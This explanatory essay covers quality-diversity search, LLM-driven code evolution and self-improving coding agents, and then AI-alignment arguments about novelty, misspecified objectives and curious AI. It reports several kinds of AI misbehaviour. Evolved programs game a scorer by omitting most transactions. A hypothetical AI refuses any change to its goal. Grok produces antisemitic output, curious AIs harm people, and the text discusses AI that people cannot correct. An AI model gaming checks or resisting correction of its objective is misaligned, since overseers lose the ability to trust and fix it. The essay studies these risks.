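Lehman and Stanley, who developed novelty search, also devised a version that rewards performance without using a grid. In *novelty search with local competition*, each solution has two scores: its average distance from its 15 nearest neighbours, as in ordinary novelty search, and its performance relative to those neighbours. The algorithm pursues both without combining them into a weighted sum. According to Mouret and Clune, Lehman and Stanley argued that ranking every creature by speed makes bacteria compete with bears, which is a poor way to find the fastest of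 each. In the method's first demonstration, a single run produced simulated creatures with various bodies and ways of walking.

The designer does not have to choose bands, but the solutions used for comparison change during the search. Early on, a solution's neighbours may be very unlike it because the archive is still sparse. Solutions also compete across the whole population on their relative scores, so the search favours places where one solution is far ahead of its neighbours. MAP-Elites gives every filled cell the same chance of being selected, which makes its behaviour easier to predict, and it did better on all four of Mouret and Clune's measures in the neural-network test.

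### Return, then explore

Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced Go-Explore in 2019 for video games with very rare rewards. It keeps an archive of situations the player has reached and how to get back to each one. The algorithm picks a stored situation, returns there without exploring on the way, and then tries new moves. Any new situation goes into the archive, and a better route to a known situation replaces the old one.

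Returning to a point already reached before exploring further can save many attempts when success takes many steps. Suppose a game has ten doors in a row, and a player moving at random has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching each next door. Starting from the beginning each time, the player needs ten billion attempts on average to get through all ten. Now suppose the player starts each attempt from a random choice among the points reached so far, and stops on reaching the next door. The first door then takes 10 attempts on average, the second 20 and the tenth 100, for a total of 550.

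If the player always returned to the furthest door, 100 attempts would be enough. The other 450 come from revisiting earlier doors, which is worthwhile only if the furthest door might lead to a dead end. The method also requires a way to return to earlier points. A computer can restore a saved game, and a factory can usually repeat an old recipe, but the factory can't undo a trial that has damaged a machine.

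### Language models as the source of changes

Classic evolutionary methods change solutions at random, which works badly for computer programs because most random edits break them. A language model can read a program and write a plausible new version, so researchers can now use evolutionary search on code.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, are the best-known examples. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev et al., 2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a population of programs in which a language model alters some of the better ones and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. FunSearch divides its programs into *islands*, separately evolving populations, so that an early success in one doesn't crowd out the others. It also shows the language model several earlier programs so that the model can combine them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to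 Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve can use islands or MAP-Elites, with features such as a program's length or complexity.

Program length is easy to measure but a poor guide to how a program works. Two programs of the same length may solve a problem in completely different ways, and a grid based on length alone would keep only one of them.

### An archive of agents that rewrite themselves

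*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to coding agents that modify their own code. The system starts with one simple agent. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, the parent changes its own code, and the new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The choice of parent, which the researchers based partly on Go-Explore, weighs performance against how often the system has already used an agent:

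weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

Here a is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of working agents it has produced. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. An agent that solves half the tasks and has produced nine working agents has a weight of 0.05. One that solves 30 per cent and has produced none has a weight of 0.12, so the system is more than twice as likely to pick it. Every agent has some chance of selection unless it solves all the tasks.

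After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent on a sample of 50 tasks and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. The best agent's ancestors on SWE-bench included two that did worse than their own parents. Zhang and colleagues then changed parts of the method:

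| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive is a weak comparison, because one bad change damages every later agent. The greedy version, which always modifies the best agent, is a fairer test of whether weaker agents are worth keeping. It trailed the full system by about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, although 8 points is only four tasks. A SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 for the full system and about $10,000 for the version without an archive, so extra spending may explain part of the gap between those two. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with little variation, so its score there is less likely to be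 luck.

A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, goes further in valuing stepping stones. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that it guides the search with a measure for a whole *clade*, meaning an agent and its descendants.

### Archives against greedy search at equal cost

Few developers have checked whether their archives help enough to justify their use. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-improving systems for recommendation and ranking, which found that developers had not compared any of them with random search on the same budget. Several 2026 studies made such comparisons for program search, and most found that elaborate archives helped little.

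*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test. The researchers started with a greedy search and added the components of OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, one at a time. They tried 30 designs on 12 combinations of language model and mathematical problem, giving each design the same number of model outputs. Choosing parents from a larger set of top programs brought no significant gain. Occasionally picking a parent at random from everything tried so far helped on some combinations and hurt on others, though light exploration like this could improve results overall. The full version with MAP-Elites and islands often did worse than these simpler designs.

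No design was reliably best, so Gupta and colleagues started several at once, dropped those with poor early scores and gave their remaining budget to the others. This worked better than committing to one design picked at random. Each search method is then an option of unknown value, like the options Weitzman's searcher chooses among.

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) removes the archive. Its method asks a language model for 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, replaces that program with the best edit if the edit scores at least as well, and repeats. On a problem about fitting 26 circles into a square, it beat every published method in under five hours on eight chips. It also beat AlphaEvolve's result on a problem posed by Paul Erdős. Its margin over AlphaEvolve was less than 0.01 per cent on both problems. On the Erdős problem, adding dissimilar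 programs to the set of parents made the results worse, as did running 64 separate populations.

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) likewise used a single champion program and no database, and reports breaking ten records for $28 on Packomania, a website that lists the best known packings.

A fair comparison also has to count the tokens, or fragments of text, that a model reads and writes. Archive-based systems use more tokens per attempt because they put earlier programs into the model's instructions. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that one attempt by an evolutionary system used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, whereas writing a program from scratch used 4,000 to 6,000. When they gave both approaches the same number of tokens, evolution did at most 5 per cent better than independent attempts from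 scratch in 12 of 15 comparisons, and 23 to 28 per cent better in the other three.

Those three all involved the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle between them is as large as possible. Improvements on this problem keep building on earlier ones for a long time, which favours a method that can reuse earlier programs. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, so these margins may understate its advantage. The method it was compared with had no memory, so the study measures the benefit of building on earlier programs, not of keeping a varied archive.

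The amount of search can also change which system comes first. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three evolutionary systems on planning data transfers. The system that came last on one run came first on the best of 40 runs.

These results do not contradict the maze experiments, because whether an objective is deceptive depends on the search method, as the attempts to reproduce the Picbreeder skull showed. A language model can rewrite a whole program in one step, so it may get past obstacles that trap a search making small random changes. When it can, attempts to build on weaker programs are wasted. The Darwin Gödel Machine's advantage over its greedy version suggests that some searches over code still benefit from an archive, but this evidence comes from far fewer runs than Gupta and colleagues' comparison.

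### Sorting ideas instead of programs

An archive can also store ideas that nobody has tried. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that keeps a pool of written proposals. A language model sorts them into clusters, such as "metadata stratification" for choosing training data, and ranks both the clusters and the ideas within them. For each experiment, it decides whether to explore or exploit once for the cluster and once for the idea, so it can try an unlikely idea in a promising cluster or the best idea in a neglected one. Another component checks that the finished code implements the idea, so that the archive doesn't credit a score to the wrong idea.

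In one round of a task about choosing training data, AIM tried two ideas from its top cluster. The highest-ranked idea scored 0.119, and the one ranked fifth of six scored 0.377, tying the best result so far.

Choi and colleagues compared AIM with other agents under the same limits on time and number of experiments. AIM averaged 67.0 per cent on five tasks about speeding up software, against 65.4 for the best of the other agents, and 55.8 against 50.9 on five longer tasks. On one of the software tasks, replacing the clusters and rankings with a plain list of ideas lowered the score from 90.5 to 85.9.

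AIM lost heavily on the data-selection task, where it averaged 61.8 against 82.7 for AdaEvolve, which searches over programs. The researchers suggest that this task rewards steady tuning of one recipe. They also derived a formula for when breadth helps. Suppose there are K possible directions, of which G are nearly as good as the best, and the agent tries C different ones. The chance that it tries at least one of the good ones is

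1 − choose(K − G, C)/choose(K, C),

where choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things from a. With 20 directions and three tries, the chance is 15 per cent if only one direction is good, 60 per cent if five are and 89 per cent if ten are. An agent in the last situation has little reason to keep looking for new directions and would do better to refine what it has.

The formula assumes that all untried directions look equally promising. It also treats a direction as found once the agent has tried it, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that some ideas need a lot of refinement before their worth is visible. For example, a new process may start out expensive and get cheaper over time, and counting the directions tried would make the search for it look finished too soon.

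### Choosing the axes

Whoever designs a grid decides which differences between solutions matter. Pugh and colleagues call a feature *aligned* with performance if finding new values of it tends to lead to better solutions. A robot's final position in a maze is aligned, because a robot that keeps reaching new positions will eventually reach the exit. The number of legs on a walking creature isn't aligned, because adding legs doesn't in itself make it walk better. They found that on sufficiently deceptive problems, an archive built on a poorly aligned feature may never contain the best solutions. To address this, they ran the search with several sets of features at once.

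Each added feature multiplies the number of cells. If every feature is divided into ten bands, three features give 1,000 cells and six give a million. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, acknowledge that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations, and propose reducing the number by using what the best solutions in different cells have in common. In Mouret and Clune's smallest experiment, a real robot arm made 640 attempts to fill a single row of 64 cells. At one trial a month, the factory would need 53 years to make that many attempts, so its archive could have only a handful of cells.

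An archive can also fill up with solutions that cheat. In Oved and colleagues' token study, the top-scoring program for a scheduling task placed only 3 of 300 transactions, and the scoring program did not detect the omission. In one run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick. Variety in the archive does not prevent this if the features do not separate valid solutions from ones that cheat.

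### New to whom?

The cells of a MAP-Elites grid are fixed from the start. A folding bracket would have to compete on cost and weight like any other, because the grid has no place for folding. Mouret and Clune therefore say that MAP-Elites can't, by definition, produce the open-ended evolution found in nature, where new species create niches for others. (Beavers, for example, build ponds.)

Hughes and colleagues (2024) proposed a definition of open-endedness that does not fix the kinds in advance. A system is open-ended if it produces a sequence of artefacts that are both *novel* and *learnable* to an observer. Suppose the observer has seen the first part of the sequence and tries to predict later artefacts. The sequence is novel if, for any later artefact, there is an even later one that is harder to predict, which rules out a machine that repeats itself. It is learnable if seeing more of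 the sequence always makes a given later artefact easier to predict, which rules out a screen of random pictures.

Whether a system meets the definition depends heavily on the observer. An observer who measures only the strength of steel will miss a new grain structure, and one with a short memory will count old designs as new. A long machine-written proof may be learnable to another machine but look like noise to a person. The definition also doesn't require that what the system produces be valuable. A system that invented ever more intricate wallpaper patterns could qualify if its observer could learn the rules behind them.

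*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an archive-based system, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. The first method wrote programs independently, and the second showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully. The first matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and the second on six, although the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

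How people had posed the problem mattered more. On one of the nine problems, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that a program could search a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. The second gain was about 20 times as large as the first, and it came from a change that none of the systems could have made, because people had fixed the formulation before the search began.

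## Valuing novelty for its own sake

Archives and novelty bonuses are mostly used to help solve a task, and a designer with a faster route to the best solution could do without them. But some people value novelty for its own sake, and would prefer a varied future to a repetitive one even if the variety improved nothing else.

### An optimiser that finishes exploring

*In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) imagines a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. At first it does a lot of research, because a better way to make paperclips or to harvest material from stars will lead to many more paperclips. As research yields less, the machine does less of it and makes more paperclips, always by the best method it has found. In the end it repeats that method for as long as the material lasts, which is consistent with its objective.

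Yudkowsky thinks that people may have evolved boredom because it made their ancestors explore, but that they now want a steady supply of new things for its own sake. He ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's value.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument about an AI that wants to eat tasty cheesecake. The AI can't calculate the best recipe, so it has to try the plausible ones. If it had a billion galaxies, it might spend a million years and one whole galaxy on trials, never making the same cheesecake twice. Once the expected gain from a better recipe was negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake found so far. The trials would take a billionth of its resources, so they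 would be worthwhile if they made the later cheesecakes more than a billionth tastier.

The share of resources spent on new recipes shrinks as resources grow. Suppose a recipe's tastiness is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the AI decides in advance how many recipes to try before repeating the best. With ingredients for 100 cheesecakes, it should try 13 recipes. With ingredients for a million, it should try about 1,400, or 0.14 per cent of the total. Multiplying the resources by 100 increases the number of new recipes only about tenfold.

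Such an AI also wouldn't adopt a taste for novelty after learning how much people enjoy it. The supplement describes an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It can predict that if it rewrote itself to pursue happiness, it would be happy and would never want to change back. But it would then make fewer cubes, and it refuses because it judges the change by its current goal. A person would refuse a pill that caused an obsession with titanium cubes for the same reason.

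This argument applies to an AI that starts without a taste for novelty. According to the supplement, training might still instil one, for example if developers rewarded an AI early on for exploring at random. The supplement suggests that this drive would probably differ from human curiosity, and that the AI might replace it with a calculation of the value of information, which serves the same purpose more efficiently.

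### The right level of novelty

Yudkowsky accepts some kinds of repetition. Some activities, such as breathing or cell division, are so basic that nobody could avoid repeating them, and they support everything else. Others, such as thinking or changing one's beliefs in response to evidence, are so general that they leave room for immense variety. He wants novelty at the levels between these, where people play games, make art and solve problems.

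The same activity can look new at one level and repetitive at another. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess computer that enjoys every game because the opponents and positions keep changing. Then it gains the ability to watch its own program, which runs the same routine at every move. He suggests that a mind able to edit itself could reasonably choose not to be bored by repetition at that level, just as people aren't bored by breathing.

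A measure of novelty can count too much as new, or too little. If a civilisation counted a change in the shade of a few pixels as new, it could play one video game level for ever without getting bored. If it found everything repetitive after one try, it would never play a game for long enough to get good at it.

Yudkowsky roughly defines something as novel if it contains something learnable that earlier insights don't cover. Like the learning-progress bonus, this definition excludes the noisy TV but not useless learning, so someone still has to decide which insights matter.

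### Does maximising produce boredom anyway?

Tim Tyler, who commented on the essay, argues that anything that efficiently searches a mostly unexplored space will avoid sampling the same region repeatedly, which he sees as the main sign of boredom. In his view, the paperclip machine repeats itself only because the example assumes that it has nothing useful left to find. He therefore calls boredom a universal instrumental value, and thinks that natural selection has already given people roughly the useful amount of it. Yudkowsky replied in 2011 that ideal decision-makers would indeed all balance exploring and exploiting in the same way, but that people would find the resulting future worthless. Tyler objected that Yudkowsky had asserted this without much argument.

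The cheesecake calculation supports Tyler for small budgets, since the AI with 100 cheesecakes uses 13 per cent of them for trials. It supports Yudkowsky for large budgets, but only because no recipe can score above 1. If the tastiness of the best recipe found instead kept growing with the square root of the number tried, the AI should spend about a third of its resources on new recipes, however large its budget, though it would still spend the other two-thirds repeating the best one.

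Part of the disagreement is about whether useful discoveries run out. They probably do for paperclips, because a paperclip needs some minimum of material and energy, but they may not for a goal like proving theorems. Tyler's point about natural selection is weaker. People have short lives and changing surroundings, so the amount of boredom that is useful to them is little evidence of how much would be useful to an optimiser with a billion galaxies.

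Yudkowsky wants more than endless useful discoveries. The paperclip machine might study metallurgy forever, but it would compose music only if music led to more paperclips.

### Do people want novelty for itself?

In the first comment on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether this idea of boredom was common to humans or only Yudkowsky's. He pointed out that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and thought that those who want a new car every year want status rather than the chance to learn something. Another commenter replied that such lives are more varied than they look from outside, and that these people would find the repetition of a video game unbearable.

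Neither offered measurements. The experiment by Modirshanechi and colleagues suggests that some people are drawn to novelty even without a payoff, but they were drawn to rarely seen images, whereas Yudkowsky has new insights in mind.

People also differ in how much novelty they want. One commenter contrasted players who enjoy the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times with players who need each new Final Fantasy, and argued that an AI would waste resources by forcing ever more complex games on the first group. Another pointed out that interest recovers with time. Strawberries every six months may never be as good as the first time, but they needn't keep getting worse. Someone whose interest always recovers could rotate through a fixed list of pleasures and never need a new one. An objective that valued novelty equally for everyone would therefore give some people far too much of it.

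Some people hold that boredom is merely instrumental, valued only for its results. It leads people to find useful work, show off their abilities and make friends, and a person who never got bored would achieve little. The usual reply compares boredom with the fear of heights. Evolution produced that fear because falls are dangerous, but people feel it without calculating the danger and would feel it even where it served no purpose. In the same way, people dislike boredom directly.

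That reply doesn't settle what people should preserve. A developer who cared only about ability might give an AI built-in boredom early in training and let it fade as the AI learned better ways to decide when to explore. If boredom is valuable only as a means, nothing is lost when it fades.

Suppose a perfectly reliable adviser told everyone the best thing to do next, so that trying new things could no longer bring anyone more money, friends, status or skill. Someone who would happily repeat the same excellent week for ever values novelty only as a means, while someone who would feel a loss values it for its own sake. Some people would feel that loss even if Tyler is right about how optimisers search and Hanson is right about many people's motives. That is reason enough to worry about leaving novelty out of a powerful system's objective.

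### What happens to a value that the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves how much harm such an omission can do. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. A robot pursues an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and its score either reaches a maximum or grows without limit.

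If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the robot's objective omits ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes. This may not be a disaster, since the lowest possible value could be tolerable.

Their main theorem says when the person's total value eventually falls below any level, however low. It has two conditions:

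- For any level of value, the feasible states that reach it form a *compact* set, which means roughly that they don't stretch out to infinity. If the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. How far depends on the level of value in question.

When both hold, the result does not depend on which attributes the objective mentions or how the robot pursues them. Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect the compactness condition to hold. It is enough that the benefit from a little more of an attribute, relative to the resources it uses, never rises and shrinks towards zero as the amount grows. (The proof also assumes that the separate benefits and costs add up, and that each attribute's cost per extra unit stays above some minimum.)

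Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the objective includes only revenue and engagement.

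Suppose the site starts with invented values of 2 each for revenue and engagement and about 6.8 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four equal 5, then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The incomplete objective improves things at first, so early results would not reveal the problem. The total stops falling at 14.1 because pushing diversity below zero would free no more resources. Losses can be unlimited, as in the theorem, only if an attribute can keep falling.

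Novelty doesn't fit the model perfectly, because the model assumes that reducing any attribute frees resources for the others, but a factory that stops exploring too early ends up with higher costs. So the theorem doesn't predict that an optimiser will discard useful exploration. It applies to the novelty people still want after the useful discoveries have run out, which is the part Yudkowsky and Tyler disagree about.

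One remedy is to have the robot leave every omitted attribute as it is. This prevents the loss, but it is hard to require when nobody has a full list of the attributes. Another is for people to revise the objective regularly so that it names whatever matters most at the time. In the website example, a small increase in an attribute is worth most, relative to the resources it takes, when the attribute is scarce. So once diversity has fallen to 2 and revenue has risen to 7, diversity should replace revenue in the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions keep improving the outcome as long as the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not stop them from revising its objective. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state.

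### Writing variety into the objective

Designers who know they want variety can put it in the objective. Suppose a system has 100 units to spend on products A and B, where a unit spent on A yields 10 and a unit spent on B yields 5. If the objective is 10a + 5b, with a and b the amounts spent, the system buys only A, because each unit moved to B lowers the total yield by 5.

Now let the objective be

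10√a + 5√b.

The square root gives each product diminishing returns, so the system spends on each until one more unit of either adds the same amount to the score. That happens when 5/√a = 2.5/√b, so a = 80 and b = 20. The score is then 111.8, compared with 100 for buying only A. The system is still an ordinary maximiser, and it buys B because doing so now raises the score.

This objective also rewards discovery. Suppose someone invents a third product, C, that is exactly as good as B. C is worthless under the linear objective, but under the new one the best plan is to spend about 67 units on A and 17 each on B and C, which raises the score to 122.5. The system could give up almost 17 of its 100 units to find C and still score as well as before. Once it has 20 products like B, it will give up only 4 per cent of its budget to find another, but that figure never reaches zero. The search therefore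 continues as long as the budget needed to find a new product falls along with the product's value.

However, a product can be too poor to include. With a plain square root, the first tiny amount of any product is extremely valuable for its size, so the system buys a little of every product, however bad. Adding 1 inside each root, as in 10√(1 + a), prevents this. The system then buys none of a third product if its multiplier is below about 1.1.

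Rewarding variety does not guarantee continuing novelty, though. If the system gets 100 units each month and scores each month separately, it will buy 80 of A and 20 of B every month. To keep it trying new products, a and b must count everything it has ever bought. After 80 units of A, one more adds only about 0.56, whereas the first unit of a new product as good as B adds 5. To allow for interest that recovers, as with the strawberries, old purchases could gradually drop out of the count.

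The designer also has to decide what counts as a separate product. If the system can count red A and blue A as different, it can buy 50 of each and score 141, more than it got from buying A and B. This is the same problem as with the pixels in a slightly different shade.

### Ranking by distinctiveness

Economists have a way to count differences by degree. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, asked how to preserve the most biological diversity on a limited budget. Noah has too little room for every species and needs a simple rule for which to take. As Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) explains, the rule gives each species a score:

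R = (D + U) × ΔP/C.

Here D is the distinctiveness of the species, which could depend on how long ago it shared an ancestor with its nearest relative. U is its direct value to people, for being useful or lovable. ΔP is how much a project raises its chance of survival, and C is the project's cost. Noah takes the species with the highest scores until the ark is full.

The table applies the rule to four invented projects, with costs in millions of pounds.

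| Project | D | U | ΔP | C | Score | Score without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard with no close relatives | 9 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Songbird with many close relatives | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Popular crane | 2 | 8 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Toad with no close relatives, already safe | 9 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

Distinctiveness moves the lizard from third place to first. It doesn't help the toad much, because the toad will probably survive anyway. This is still a cost-effectiveness rule, so an efficient system can favour unusual options if difference is part of the output it measures.

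Weitzman deliberately kept diversity (D) separate from direct benefits (U). In *What to Preserve* (1993), he notes that people who want to save the whooping crane in the name of diversity often mean that it is beautiful or majestic. Those are good reasons, but they belong in U. He defines diversity as how dissimilar the members of a whole collection are, and says that a real conservation objective might also include direct benefits.

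Diversity is a property of the whole collection, so the distinctiveness of one species depends on the others. Suppose two frogs share nine units of ancestry that no other animal has, and each has one unit of its own. If the second frog is certain to survive, losing the first reduces diversity by one unit. If the second has only a 50 per cent chance of surviving, losing the first reduces diversity by 5.5 units on average, because the shared ancestry might then disappear too. A list of fixed scores can't account for this dependence. Marginal Revolution describes the rule as optimal "to second-order", meaning it is a good approximation but not exact.

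The rule is for saving what already exists. It could also rank attempts to create something new if D measured how different the result would be from everything that already exists and ΔP were the chance of success. Red A and blue A would then get almost no credit for being different. A designer would still have to choose the units of D, which set how much direct value to give up for a more unusual result.

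### Making curiosity the main goal

Elon Musk has proposed making curiosity the central goal of an AI. In April 2023 he told Fox News that he planned an AI that would seek truth and try to understand the nature of the universe, as Dezeen reported when he launched the company xAI that July. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes Musk's case for a "maximally curious" AI. Musk argued that programming morality raises the question of whose morality to use. He thought an AI that wanted to understand the universe would favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not".

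He has kept to this idea. The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity* quotes a clip, widely shared in early 2026, in which he says that "maximally curious AI is the safest AI". SpaceX acquired xAI effective 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe* page says its chatbot, Grok, exists to "maximize truth and objectivity", but doesn't mention curiosity.

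Musk gave the fullest version on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He argued that understanding the universe requires curiosity and continued existence, so an AI with that goal would want intelligence to spread and would want to see how humanity develops. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that people try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to expand. Musk replied that people have set up protected areas for chimpanzees. Patel then asked why an AI wouldn't prefer something more interesting than people. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would free only enough resources for a tiny increase in the number of identical robots, and would destroy all the information that humanity holds.

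This argument relies on diminishing returns, and it works against identical robots. But Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot. If it used the square-root objective and found each kind as interesting as humanity, humanity would get about a millionth of the resources. That might be plenty for people to live on, but the amount would depend on how interesting they were compared with the alternatives, not on how well they lived.

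### Interest is not care

Alexander's main objection is that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their research usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people, work out the general principles and then study simulations that need few resources.

A novelty-seeking AI could also lose interest in people. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, learned what happened, and went back to less pleasant experiments. Even if humanity kept changing and so always offered something new, as the usual defence holds, an AI that valued only new knowledge would compare people with every other source of it. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* similarly argues that happy, healthy, free people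 are an inefficient way to use resources to produce truth.

It is also unclear what a formal measure of curiosity would favour. Alexander suggests that if the AI valued complexity in the sense used in information theory, it might prefer random noise to people. A computer can compress a photograph of a street because the picture has patterns, but it can't do the same with random static, so static scores higher on a measure based on the length of the compressed file. Rewarding learning progress avoids this error, but that reward fades once the AI has learned how people behave, so the AI may then lose interest in them.

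Developers would also struggle to give an AI the kind of curiosity they intended. Alexander imagines one that explores lost cities and distant moons throughout its training. It might really want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which a powerful AI could achieve by emptying the solar system. Instructions can also have very different effects from those developers want, as happened with Grok in a case involving truth-telling rather than curiosity. According to the book supplement, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations.

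These objections apply when curiosity is the main goal. Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole plan for making AI safe. A system that also gave enough weight to people's welfare could be curious about them without treating them as specimens.

Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop. Musk, however, told Patel that people won't control something vastly more intelligent than they are. The blogger TheZvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, credits him for admitting this but considers his plans for what happens next poorly thought out. In August 2026 Musk told staff at Cursor, which SpaceX had bought, that AI will inevitably become impossible to control and that SpaceX should therefore build it before others do. Landymore (2026),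 in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objects that if nobody can control it, it shouldn't matter who builds it first.

It could matter if the first builder chose the AI's goals and the goals lasted. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy requires that people can keep revising the objective. If Musk is right about control, nobody could later correct a faulty definition of curiosity or add a value the builder had forgotten.

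## Harm from exploration without limits

If an AI has a faulty goal that nobody can correct, the mistake lasts, but the arguments for exploring mostly depend on mistakes being temporary. A patient system could try long shots because a failed trial used up only one round, and novelty search could test so many controllers because a simulated robot that hits a wall starts its next run undamaged.

Most of the mathematics of learning relies on the same assumption. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions of it. Some theorists return the agent to its starting point at regular intervals. Others assume that the agent can always get from any situation to any other (an *ergodic* environment). Still others judge the agent only by how well it does from its current position, so an agent in a hopeless position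 counts as a success because no action could improve its results.

The "Heaven or Hell" problem shows that some assumption is necessary. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. No way of learning can guarantee a good result, because the agent can find out which action is which only by taking one.

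### Why an agent that tries everything comes to harm

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies asymptotically optimal agents. An agent's *value* is its expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best value possible from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. Computable environments are all the worlds that a computer program could simulate, including ones whose rules change. For a *weakly asymptotically optimal* agent, only the average gap over its lifetime has to shrink to zero.

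The theorem also assumes *No Heaven*, which means that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1. The agent therefore never reaches a position from which it will get almost the maximum reward for ever, though it may still get the maximum in some rounds, even infinitely many.

Suppose a strongly asymptotically optimal agent has pressed a certain button 50 times and will never press it again, although it keeps having the chance. Its experience fits the true environment and an imaginary one equally well, where the imaginary one is identical except that the 51st press brings maximum reward for ever. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both and never presses again. By the No Heaven assumption, its value stays some distance below 1, but in the imaginary environment a single press would give it a value of 1. The agent therefore falls short of optimal in a computable environment,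 which violates its guarantee. The same argument applies after any number of presses, so the agent must keep pressing for ever. It must also keep trying every other course of action that a program could choose, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

Suppose one of those courses of action has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The agent's chance of surviving is at most about 37 per cent over 1,000 attempts and about 0.005 per cent over 10,000, and it is zero if the attempts never end.

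The full theorem covers any event. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes *inaccessible*, meaning that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or *incapacitated*, meaning unable to destroy itself. An agent acting freely in the real world can usually find some way to destroy itself, so losing every way would mean losing most of its freedom. The event could also be a fire that burns down the factory. The same result holds for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, except that opportunities count only if they make up a lasting share of its life.

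One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but he could only find out by jumping.

The theorem doesn't show when the harm will happen, and an agent that explores less and less often might run safely for centuries. The theorem also applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. For example, if a factory controller's designers let it assume that the 51st press works like the first 50, it has no reason to keep pressing. The No Heaven assumption limits the theorem less than it seems to, because the asymptotically optimal agents that researchers have designed so far keep trying everything even where the assumption fails.

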